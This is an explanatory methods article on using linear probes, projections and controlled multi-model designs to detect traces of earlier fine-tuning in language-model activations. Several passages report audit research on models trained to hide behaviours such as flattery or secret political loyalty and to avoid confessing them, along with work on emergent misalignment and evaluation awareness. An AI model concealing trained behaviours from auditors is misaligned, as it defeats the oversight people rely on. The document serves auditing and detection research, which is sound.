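# Detecting traces of earlier fine-tuning in language-model activations with linear probes and directions

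## What an earlier fine-tuning stage can leave in a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first train it for a long time on text of every kind (pretraining), then in shorter rounds (fine-tuning) that turn it into an assistant, teach it a skill or correct a fault. All the rounds change the same weights, the numbers that determine how the network computes, so a later round can hide what an earlier one did. A model that acquired a fault in one round and lost it in the next may give the same answers as a model that never had the fault.

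Anyone with a model's weights can record its activations as well as its answers. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes at every step as it reads a text. Researchers use linear probes and projections onto a direction to test whether these numbers still show traces of an earlier round of training. Both methods require little arithmetic, and the main difficulty is deciding what a positive result is evidence for.

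### Activations and the residual stream

Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network passes these through a stack of layers, from about a dozen in small models to many dozens in large ones. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. A prompt of 20 tokens in a model with 16 layers therefore has 320 activations to measure. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that the activation at one token can draw on those at earlier tokens but not later ones, and that the model produces its answer from the last token of the prompt, after the final layer. If a prompt presents a text and then asks a question about it, whatever the model extracts from the text has to reach the answer through the tokens that come after the text, and a trace at the text's own tokens may never reach it.

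Most of the activations in this literature come from the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, so a measurement in the middle of the network can pick up something that an early layer wrote. This persistence runs from layer to layer while the model reads one prompt; whether anything persists from one round of training to the next is a separate empirical question. Single entries of the vector have no special meaning, because rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read and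 write it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore usually look along directions, which combine many entries, rather than at single entries.

### Stages, checkpoints and a running example

A fine-tuning stage is one continuous period of further training on one dataset with one objective. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents every step of a real sequence of stages. The researchers pretrained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics and code, and then trained on long documents. To make the reasoning version, they added supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, then direct preference optimization, in which it learns to prefer the better of two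 answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own attempts. They released the intermediate checkpoints along with the final ones, so the Olmo models are a common choice for research on training history.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on dataset A and then on dataset B. Dataset A contains questions and answers about a thousand invented towns, and every answer flatters the person who asked. Dataset B does the same for a thousand other invented towns, but its answers are plain. After both stages, the model no longer flatters anyone. For comparison, the developer also trains a skipped-stage model, which starts from the same checkpoint and gets the same training on B but none on A.

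A trace is a measurable difference in activations caused by the earlier stage, A. Comparing the finished model with the starting checkpoint shows the combined effects of A and the later stage, B. Isolating the effect of A requires comparing the finished model with the skipped-stage model, because those two differ only through A and chance variation between training runs. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the older OLMo 2, applies a similar principle by giving its treated model and its control the same settings in every post-training stage.

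We can expect some effects of training on A to survive training on B, because training on B rewards good answers about the towns in B and doesn't push the model to undo internal changes that leave those answers unharmed. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) tentatively offers this explanation for a signal of training order that persisted through long further training.

### A probe and a projection, worked with numbers

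A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes an activation h and returns the probability of a label, while the language model stays fixed:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries of w and h and adds the results, and the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the offset b so that p is high for examples with the label and low for the others.

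Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands. The label is "this town comes from dataset A", and fitting the probe gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The name of a town from A produces h = (1.5, 0.5), so w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p = 0.82. The name of a town from B produces h = (0.5, 1.0), so w·h + b = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and p = 0.27. With the cut-off at 0.5, the probe gets both towns right.

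A projection is the dot product h·u with a vector u of length one, and it measures how far the activation h lies along u. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) write it in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* as the dot product with a direction d divided by its length. The direction is often a difference of means. For example, if the activations average (4, 5) over flattering answers and (1, 1) over plain ones, the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The town activation from A then projects to 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.3, and the one from B to 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1.

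The probe separates the two towns easily, but their projections onto the flattery direction u are nearly equal. These results are compatible because the two directions were chosen differently. Apart from a scale factor, w·h is also a projection, but w was fitted to separate these towns, while u was computed from a contrast between answers, without using the towns. High probe accuracy means that some direction separates the labels, whereas a raised projection means that the activations have moved along a particular direction the investigator chose beforehand.

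Saurez and colleagues partly explain why linear probes work in deep nonlinear networks. They note that the parts of a transformer (the architecture of nearly all current language models) exchange information through linear maps, and they prove that any feature such a map can read must occupy the same subspace in every context. The theorem assumes that the feature is linearly readable, so it doesn't show that every trace is linear. A failed linear probe is therefore only weak evidence that there is no trace. In one of their experiments, a two-layer transformer with a nonlinear output network, trained on modular division, reached about 95% validation accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%.

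### Four claims about what remains

Researchers need different measurements to show that a probe can detect an earlier fine-tuning stage, that the model still carries the behaviour from that stage, and that this behaviour still affects its answers. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

| Claim | In the running example | Measurement that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Origin: activations reveal which stage a piece of data came from | The activation at a town's name gives away whether the town stood in A or in B | Accuracy of a linear probe on towns that played no part in its fitting |
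| 2. Displacement: the model's activations as a whole lie elsewhere than those of a model that skipped the stage | A recipe that mentions no town produces shifted activations | Average difference between the two models' activations on the same texts |
| 3. Raised direction: a direction tied to a behaviour stays raised after the behaviour has gone | The model no longer flatters, yet its activations lie further along the flattery direction | Projection in both models, together with a count of flattering answers |
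| 4. Use: the model uses what remains | Some answers would come out differently without the trace | An intervention that removes or alters the trace while the model runs |

There is direct evidence that a model's activations can reveal which fine-tuning stage a name came from. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a small Llama model on six datasets in turn, and their probes distinguished names in the first dataset from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. This result doesn't show how the model treats text that contains none of those names.

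Displacement can occur without any such fact. If training on A had moved every activation by the same amount in the same direction, the activations would clearly differ from the skipped-stage model's, but the shift would not help a probe for a town's origin. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtract a base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at the same token, δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(base), and find that the average difference on unrelated web text reveals the subject of a narrow fine-tune. In their models, though, that fine-tune was the most recent stage. This is like measuring straight after A in the running example, so it doesn't show how much of the shift would remain after B.

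Identifying a raised direction takes evidence about both behaviour and activations, but many studies supply only behavioural evidence. For example, in emergent misalignment, a model trained on harmful examples from one narrow field starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) fine-tunes such models again on well-behaved data, pairing each of twelve kinds of harmful training with each of twelve kinds of repair, and finds few misaligned answers afterwards in most combinations. A count of answers cannot show whether the projection onto the internal direction also fell. Testing that would require comparing projections onto a direction like the one in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which is derived from contrasts between aligned and misaligned responses. With the toy numbers, a projection of 1.3 in the finished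 model would indicate a raised direction if the skipped-stage model had 0.7 at the same token, but 1.3 alone would not.

The comparison also guards against mistaking something that predates A for a trace of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) follows a probe direction for whether a prompt looks like a test through the training stages of Olmo models. After supervised fine-tuning, the direction hardly changed. Its cosine similarity between later stages was at least 0.998, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. But the base model already had a related direction, with a similarity of 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.83 in the 32-billion one. An investigator with only the last checkpoint could easily have concluded that post-training created the direction.

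Use is the hardest of the four to establish, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. In six base models and their post-trained versions, Laubrock found that probes decoded whether a negated statement was true at or near ceiling accuracy, yet the answers of several base models did not reflect it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model to report which stage a name came from with 79.8% accuracy, but they do not claim that it uses this information in ordinary operation. Evidence of use comes from intervening on the activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in a 32-billion-parameter model, projecting a "persona" direction out of the activations cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while projecting out a random direction had no comparable effect.

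### Why anyone wants to know

People outside a company rarely know how it trained its model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. The mean was 41 points out of 100, 17 fewer than the year before, and training data was among the persistent gaps. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26, although both release model weights. Tests on activations have the most to offer in cases like these, because outsiders can record everything the model computes but know little about how it was trained. However, the auditor has no skipped-stage model for comparison and often cannot make one, so an audit can find good reasons for suspicion more easily than it can show a trace in the strict sense.

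A company may also have trained a model to keep quiet about an earlier stage. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained them not to confess. An automated investigator with ordinary chat access named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or alter activations helped less. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and then received the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference on models that had learned it from example conversations. None of these tools was a trained linear probe, so the result does not settle what probes could do, but it is a reason for modest expectations.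 The results also call for caution because Sheshadri and colleagues trained the two stages as separate sets of added weights, froze the first set while training the second, and summed them at the end. This kept the first stage's change intact, whereas an ordinary second stage could have overwritten it.

Developers can also use the test after correcting a fault, because good behaviour alone doesn't show whether the correction removed the underlying property or only suppressed it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, observed both outcomes in small transformers that had learned an artificial grammar. When they trained the models further on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules, the other half's share of the output soon fell from about one half to nearly zero. Internally, however, the models still represented a dropped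 rule and a kept rule with the same meaning as equivalent, and this changed only after orders of magnitude more training steps. The time to suppress the output grew in inverse proportion to the learning rate (the size of each training step), and the time to lose the internal representation grew with its inverse square. A correction at a tenth of the learning rate would take ten times as long to change the output and a hundred times as long to change the internal representation. Luo and colleagues saw a similar lag in a model that had learned two languages and was then trained on one. In both cases the older material came from pretraining, and the traces of a short fine-tuning stage may be shallower and disappear sooner.

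Traces also matter to researchers who develop detection methods, because they test these methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual property. They hope the results carry over to models that acquired a property through normal training. But Minder and colleagues found that the narrow fine-tuning behind most model organisms left strong traces, while broad fine-tuning of the kind that makes a chat assistant left few or none that their method could detect. A method can therefore work on every available model organism and still fail on normally trained models. The difference in traces seems to come largely from how uniform the narrow training data is, since mixing in one sample of general web text for every ten fine-tuning samples was enough to weaken the traces substantially.

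## Choosing the models, prompts and extraction settings to compare

A probe learns from labelled activations, and the labels can distinguish either items within one model or two models from each other. To label items, the investigator sorts them by the stage they came from, which in the running example means labelling each town as A or B. To label models, the investigator runs the same prompts through two checkpoints and trains the probe to identify which checkpoint produced each activation. Claims about origin need labels within one model, while claims about displacement and raised directions need a comparison between models. In that comparison, probe accuracy is almost worthless as evidence.

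Labels within one model work only if the items differ only in the stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave real people random aliases, so that pretraining offered no cue, and used datasets that were alike except for the people in them. The town example doesn't meet this condition because only A's answers flatter, so a probe might respond to a town's association with flattery rather than to when the model learned about it. A developer interested in timing would have to write both datasets in the same style. The same procedure should also fail when there is no training order to detect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' probes stayed at 50% on a model trained on all the datasets mixed together from the start, and on a model without any fine-tuning.

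### Why two models are nearly always separable

Suppose that the activations of two models follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, and that their means differ by a shift δ. If both models supply equally many activations, the best accuracy a linear classifier can reach is

Φ(½ √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) gives the same result as an error rate. The square root is the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations. The best cut-off lies halfway, hence the factor ½.

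If 400 independent coordinates are each shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, each contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the sum under the root, which comes to 16. The distance is then 4, and the accuracy is Φ(2), about 98%. A classifier with only one of these coordinates would reach Φ(0.1), or 54%, and a plot of that coordinate would show two curves almost on top of each other. With 4,096 independent coordinates, a common width for the residual stream, a shift of one sixteenth of a standard deviation in each would give the same distance.

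Real coordinates are correlated, which can change the accuracy considerably. If every pair of the 400 coordinates had a correlation of 0.1 and all of them shifted the same way, the accuracy would drop to 62%. But a shift along a direction in which activations hardly vary would be easier to detect than the example suggests. The formula also assumes that the classifier knows the means and the covariance. *High-dimensional Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2018) reports that the standard rule, which estimates them from samples, can fail completely in high dimensions, so a probe trained on too few prompts can miss a real shift.

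Fine-tuning can change a language model's activations only slightly overall while changing the features within them much more. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on four separate tasks. The cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning never fell below 0.96. Chopra then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few out of many thousand learned features. The similarity between those features fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer.

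Outputs alone are enough to tell models apart. *AgentProv* (2026) compared 36 models by which tools they chose to call, with 20 prompt templates and 50 samples for each, and its statistical tests distinguished all 630 pairs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), two cat-and-dog image classifiers had clearly separable activations even though they differed only in which dog pictures they were trained on. A probe that identifies the finished model with 99% accuracy therefore shows that two sets of weights differ, which the investigator already knew. The useful evidence is the direction of the shift in activations and its size compared with the shifts in other models, so the choice of those models matters more than the choice of classifier.

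### The four-model design and an irrelevant stage

Including or skipping each of two fine-tuning stages gives four models. A fifth model replaces stage A with stage C, which is equally long training on irrelevant data. All five start from the same checkpoint. The numbers are invented. They represent projections onto the flattery direction, averaged over the same prompts for each model, and they extend the earlier example, which used 1.3 for the finished model and 0.7 for the model that skipped a stage.

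| Model | Projection | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6 | The direction was already raised before any fine-tuning |
| A only | 2.1 | The measurement cannot register A even when A is fresh |
| B only (skipped-stage model) | 0.7 | B produced the rise by itself |
| A then B (finished model) | 1.3 | (the model under test) |
| C then B | 0.8 | Any additional stage before B would have had the same effect |

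Training on A raised the projection from 0.6 to 2.1, an increase of 1.5. After B, the projection is 1.3 in the finished model and 0.7 in the skipped-stage model, so a difference of 0.6, or 40% of the original effect, remains. Only 0.5 of that difference is specific to A, because training on C also left an increase of 0.1. Without the A-only model, an investigator who found no difference at the end couldn't tell whether B had erased the trace or whether training on A had never changed the projection onto the chosen direction.

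*Delta Activations* (Xu, Sethi and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that subtracting models in this way is meaningful. Xu and colleagues represented each fine-tuned model by the average difference between its activations and the base model's. When they trained one model on a mixture of mathematics and commonsense questions, its shift had a similarity of 0.65 to the sum of the shifts from training on each dataset alone, compared with 0.58 and 0.48 to the individual shifts. So shifts roughly add when the datasets are mixed. They did not train on the datasets one after the other, in which case the second stage could undo part of the first.

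The irrelevant stage is the control that investigators are most tempted to leave out, but there are two reasons to include it. First, Chopra found that each of his four tasks disrupted some features unrelated to the task. Second, fine-tuning typically changes activations most near the output. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, an index of similarity between the two sets of activations (1 means the same geometry) stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two models' average activations was below 1 in most layers and rose above 12 within the final five. Fine-tuning on almost anything produces this steep rise in difference from the base model near the output, so C then B should reproduce it.

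Which training data counts as irrelevant depends on the claim being tested. If C consists of recipes, the remaining difference could come from the flattery or from training on text about invented towns. If C instead consists of plain answers about a third set of a thousand invented towns, the flattery is the only systematic difference left.

C also controls for the total amount of training. A model that skips a stage has had less training in total, and lengthening its remaining stage to compensate gives it more of B. To test whether its first stage was necessary, *Bolmo* (2025), a paper on converting language models to read bytes instead of tokens, omitted that stage and made the next one 17% longer. That is a fair way to test whether a stage is worth the training it takes. When testing for a trace, it is better to keep B identical in every model and use the model trained on C then B to match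 the total.

The settings of stage B alone can decide the result, so testing one learning rate for B measures survival only at that rate. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model drilled on repeated solutions and a model trained once on its material were both then trained on general instructions. After 40 updates at the default learning rate, the drilled model's accuracy had fallen to 41.1%, while the other's stayed around 95%. At a third of that rate, the drilled model still had 82.2% accuracy after 60 updates.

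Measuring after every training stage is also worthwhile, because a difference between models may appear only after a later one. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, pretrained small models with varying amounts of music text mixed in, then trained all of them on music until they stopped improving. At that point the models predicted music about equally well. After a third stage on chemistry, those with more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it. This was also true when every model saw the same total amount of music. These results measure prediction loss, so they don't show where in the activations the difference lay, but they are a reason not to drop a comparison because two models look alike halfway through.

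### Training runs are the unit of replication

Fine-tuning is partly random. A number called the seed sets the order of the training examples and any random starting weights, so changing the seed produces a somewhat different model. A claim about what stage A does is about the training procedure, and one finished model is only one result of that procedure, no matter how many prompts it is tested on.

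Treating measurements as independent experimental units inflates the sample size and the number of false positives, an error biologists call pseudo-replication. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment, and distinguishes it from the unit that is measured. Here the training run receives the treatment, and the 10,000 prompts are measurements on it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) applies this rule to language models and also counts the checkpoints of one run as repeated measurements.

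In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a statistically significant effect at one seed disappeared when the researchers retrained with three new seeds. Going from 2,000 to 2,348 training examples had changed the test score by −0.010, with an interval from −0.020 to −0.001, but that interval accounted only for the choice of test items. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between runs that differed only in their seed was about twice as large as the sampling variation that error bars normally show.

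Three finished runs and three skipped-stage runs are a bare minimum, and comparing several layers or directions requires more. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so every finished run would score above every skipped-stage run by chance alone one time in 20. With five runs of each kind, this would happen one time in 252.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) proposes computing confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples both seeds and test items with replacement. The average difference is recomputed for each of many resamples, and the spread of the results gives the interval. If each treated model has a partner from the same pretrained checkpoint, the method resamples them as pairs to account for their correlation. Sellam and colleagues had 25 separately pretrained models, whereas an experiment in which every run starts from one base model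 supports conclusions about that base model only.

### Prompts: content, format and length

A two-stage study needs both prompts that resemble A and prompts unrelated to it. A shift on a question about a town from A could come from what the model learned about that town, whereas a shift on recipes points to displacement. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used unrelated text, taking the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. That test would miss a trace that appears only on prompts like A's.

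Prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data do not always make models easier to distinguish, though. Xu and colleagues took 45 models fine-tuned in five fields and scored how well the activation shifts grouped them by field, on a scale from −1 to 1. Generic instruction prompts scored 0.61, Wikipedia text 0.44 and prompts from the five fields 0.42. Their explanation is that a question about medicine makes every model behave like a medical one. Five prompts did as well as twenty, and one-word prompts did worse (0.45).

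When comparing prompts within one model, differences in format are a more serious problem than differences in content. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. These probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user requests, which differ in purpose, layout and length. She first matched the lengths by sorting the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drawing as many user requests as there were questions in each bin. Then she had a language model rewrite some of the user requests as benchmark-style questions. Even with lengths matched, a probe with the usual training classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, compared with 7.2% after training on data that included both purposes in both layouts.

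The same crossing works for stages. If stage A used multiple-choice questions and stage B used open-ended ones, the test prompts should ask about towns from both stages in both formats. Another easy check is to compare the probes with simple classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) did. If a probe is barely more accurate than these classifiers, it has detected little beyond those surface features.

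The same prompt has the same length across models, but the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's and model's turns begin, can still differ. Software often applies each model's own template without notice, and a base model may have none, so it is safest to give every model exactly the same token sequence. Using activations from the models' own answers also introduces differences in answer length, a known artefact in realignment experiments. Giving all models the same prewritten answers removes these differences.

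### Token positions, precision and batch size

An activation depends heavily on the token at which it is measured. *Latent Undertow* (2026) introduced typing errors into prompts for three models and found that the activation at the altered token turned by 43 to 56 degrees, though the effect faded quickly at more distant tokens. Chopra's lowest similarity after fine-tuning, 0.96, corresponds to about 16 degrees. The models and layers differ, so the comparison is rough, but one mistyped letter can evidently move an activation further than a whole fine-tune does. Measuring at misaligned positions would therefore hide most traces of fine-tuning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoided this problem by using aliases with the same number of tokens, so every name began and ended at the same position in the test question. Where names differ in length, the best alternative is to measure at the last token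 of the name or at a fixed word after it.

The remaining settings are numerical precision, which is 32 or 16 bits per number, and batch size, the number of prompts processed together. Both affect rounding, so the same model and prompt can give slightly different activations. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much this affects probes. He ran three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with batches of 4, 8 and 16 prompts in float32, float16 and bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits than float16. He took activations at four depths, at the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. He then trained 768 probes on these activations to classify sentiment or spam, each under one configuration, and tested them under the others.

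| Where the probe reads | Verdicts that change | Where the generated tokens agreed | Where they differed | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

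At the end of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 transfers. The larger effects at later tokens come from differences in the generated text. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts, and by the 20th token a quarter of the runs were producing different words. In float32, changing the batch size altered no tokens or verdicts. Most changes in verdicts don't show up in accuracy, because verdicts that become wrong offset others that become right.

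Khatri's probes, however, had only to separate classes that lie far apart within one model, which is easy. Activations from two checkpoints can be much closer together. In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved activations by about 1% of their length. Chopra found a cosine similarity of 0.998 in an early layer after safety training, which amounts to a shift of about 6%, so the rounding error would be about a sixth as large as the effect being measured. Rounding errors from batch size have no consistent direction and largely average out over many prompts, but they can distort a single comparison. Khatri also had to discard the float16 runs on Gemma, because its activations exceeded the format's range and turned into invalid values.

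Using identical settings for every model takes no extra work and rules out the settings as a cause of differences between their activations. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) ran all five of its models in float16 for this reason. Float32 is preferable where memory allows. It is also preferable to run the same batches in the same order and to take activations from fixed text rather than from text each model generates.

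## Training probes and reading their accuracy curves

Once the activations are saved, fitting a probe takes seconds. Most of the work lies in ruling out other reasons for a high score, such as a name that appears in both training and test data. Suppose each town in the running example appears in five differently worded questions, and the label is the town's dataset, A or B. For one checkpoint, the procedure is:

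1. Run every question through the model and save one residual-stream vector per question at each layer. The vector usually comes from one fixed token. Averaging over all tokens is also common, but it loses their order.
2. Split the towns, not the questions, into training, validation and test sets, and keep at least one wording out of training.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of every entry on the training set, and use these numbers to standardise all three sets.
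4. At each layer, fit logistic regression with several penalty strengths.
5. Choose the layer and the penalty by accuracy on the validation set.
6. Score the chosen probe once on the test set, and publish the whole curve over layers next to that score.
7. Shuffle the labels between towns and repeat steps 4 to 6, at least a few hundred times.

Step 2 splits the data by town because a probe with thousands of inputs can learn to recognise individual names. A test question about a town from the training set would then measure memorisation. Minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in a word or two and have opposite labels, can cause the reverse problem. If one half of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the test sentence's closest training example has the opposite label. Both halves therefore belong on the same side of the split.

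A stricter test is to try the probe on a type of sentence it wasn't trained on. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, built four types of sentence pairs in which context determines whether an act is moral, such as accepting a gift to free an innocent prisoner or a guilty one. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, trained on three types and tested on the fourth, averaged 85% accuracy. A classifier based only on which words occurred reached 60%.

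The penalty in step 4 discourages large weights. With labels y of 0 or 1 and n training examples, the fit minimises

−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

where p is the probe's output and λ is the penalty strength. Standardising matters here because the penalty treats all weights alike. Without it, entries with large values could influence the result through small, cheap weights.

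### A protocol for few examples and many inputs

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) handles a difficult case well. It tests whether the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, taken before it writes anything, predict whether it will answer a request or reply with a clarifying question. The dataset had 100 requests, 42 of which had led to a clarifying question, and each activation had 8,192 entries. With so many more entries than requests, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling perfectly, even a random one, so high accuracy on the training data is not evidence that the activations predict the model's reply.

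Jalal-Kamali took the activation at the last prompt token, at every fourth layer, and divided the requests into five groups with similar proportions of the two labels. Each group was predicted by a probe trained on the other four. A second cross-validation within those four groups chose the penalty, which avoided setting aside a separate validation set when data was scarce. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so chance was 50% despite the uneven split.

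Accuracy was 63% at layer 0 and 74% at layer 20, and stayed between 83% and 87% from layer 36 to layer 76. For the null distribution, Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times per layer and reran the entire procedure each time, including the choice of penalty. From layer 16 on, accuracy with the real labels was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs. The p-value at those layers is (0 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 0.005, the smallest that 200 shuffles can give.

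A probe can beat a shuffled-label null by picking up a property of the prompts, so beating the null doesn't show where the information comes from. To test for this, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had written none of the replies. That probe reached 72%, presumably because some requests are visibly more ambiguous than others. The probe on the larger model scored about 14 points higher, and some of that gap may exist because the larger model represents the same prompts in more detail. In the town example, the base model can serve as this control. It was trained on neither dataset, so whatever a probe finds in it comes from pretraining or from the questions.

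I would change two things before copying this protocol for a study of training stages.

The folds balanced the labels but did not keep similar prompts together, so any prompts that shared a town or a template could appear in both the training and test data, which can inflate accuracy. The nested cross-validation chose only the penalty, not the layer, so the peak of 86.6%, the best of 20 layers, is probably a little too high.

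### What choosing the layer on test data adds

If 20 layers had the same true accuracy and independent errors, the highest measured accuracy would exceed the true accuracy by about 1.9 standard errors on average. With 100 test items and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so the overestimate would be about 7.5 points. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the actual overestimate is smaller.

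Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much choosing the best layer on test data inflates its score, though they studied models of EEG recordings (the brain's electrical activity), not language models. They probed every layer, then compared the test scores of the layer that did best on test data and the layer that did best on validation data. Across 36 combinations of model, benchmark and starting weights, choosing on test data added 0.034 to the score on average and 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of the 36, an intermediate layer chosen on test data seemed to beat the output layer, but the one chosen on validation data did worse than the output layer. Claims about where in the network a trace lies are therefore more vulnerable to this error than claims that the trace exists.

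Jeon and colleagues also ran every probe on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. In their own model, the largest surviving peak at an intermediate layer appeared in the untrained copy too, so it came from the architecture, not from training.

To account for the choice of layer in the shuffled-label null, the investigator can use the same shuffled labels at every layer, record the best layer's accuracy for each shuffle, and compare the real best accuracy with those values. Labels should also be shuffled by town rather than by question, because giving independent labels to five questions that share a town makes the null too easy to beat.

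The labels used to score shuffled probes also matter. Maruyama and Pace, in a post on harmfulness directions in OLMo, followed difference-of-means directions between harmful and harmless prompts through 39 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They measured AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, with 0.5 as chance. For their null, they shuffled the training labels 20 times but scored the resulting directions against the true test labels. The mean was 0.51, but at late checkpoints single runs landed far above or below it, so one shuffled run is not a usable null. Two random halves of a dataset differ slightly by chance, mostly along directions in which activations vary a lot. In a trained model, the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts may be one of these directions, so a chance difference can separate the true classes,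 in either the correct or the reversed order.

### Frozen and refitted probes

With several checkpoints, an investigator can train a probe on one and reuse it on the others (a frozen probe), or train a new probe on each (refitted probes). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trained ten probes on a base model, chose each probe's layer using held-out data from that model, and kept both the probes and the layers frozen when testing the model organism. Freezing prevents the data under test from influencing the probe, but it makes a low score harder to interpret.

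The toy probe from the running example, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, gave the town from A a score of 1.5 and the town from B a score of −1. Suppose later training adds (−0.5, 1) to every activation. Both scores fall by 2, to −0.5 and −3, so the frozen probe now assigns both towns to B. Its accuracy is 50%, but AUROC is still 1 because the town from A still ranks higher. The shift removes no information about the towns' origin, and standardising with the new checkpoint's means would repair the probe. If the separating direction has rotated instead, AUROC falls too, and only a refitted probe can recover the labels.

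| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | High accuracy | The old direction still separates the labels |
| Low accuracy, high AUROC | High accuracy | All activations have shifted together |
| Low AUROC | High accuracy | The labels are readable along a different direction |
| Low AUROC | Accuracy at chance | The information is gone, or no longer linearly readable |

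A probe retrained on the labels at each checkpoint can predict them from prompt content encoded in the activations, even if no trace of the earlier fine-tuning survives. High accuracy is therefore evidence of a trace only if a probe trained the same way on a control model without that fine-tuning scores lower.

In continual learning, where one network learns a series of tasks, Davari and colleagues (2022) used refitted probes to distinguish a drop in accuracy on an old task from a loss of the features needed to solve it. A network's accuracy can drop even when a new linear classifier can still solve the task from its features. Later studies of language models also test whether the probe's direction has moved.

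*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small Qwen base model with a publicly available version trained with reinforcement learning. Refitted probes distinguished mathematics problems from factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00 in both models. But the two models' difference-of-means directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.453, with a minimum of 0.173 in the middle layers. Nabi concludes that the information remained but the direction encoding it changed.

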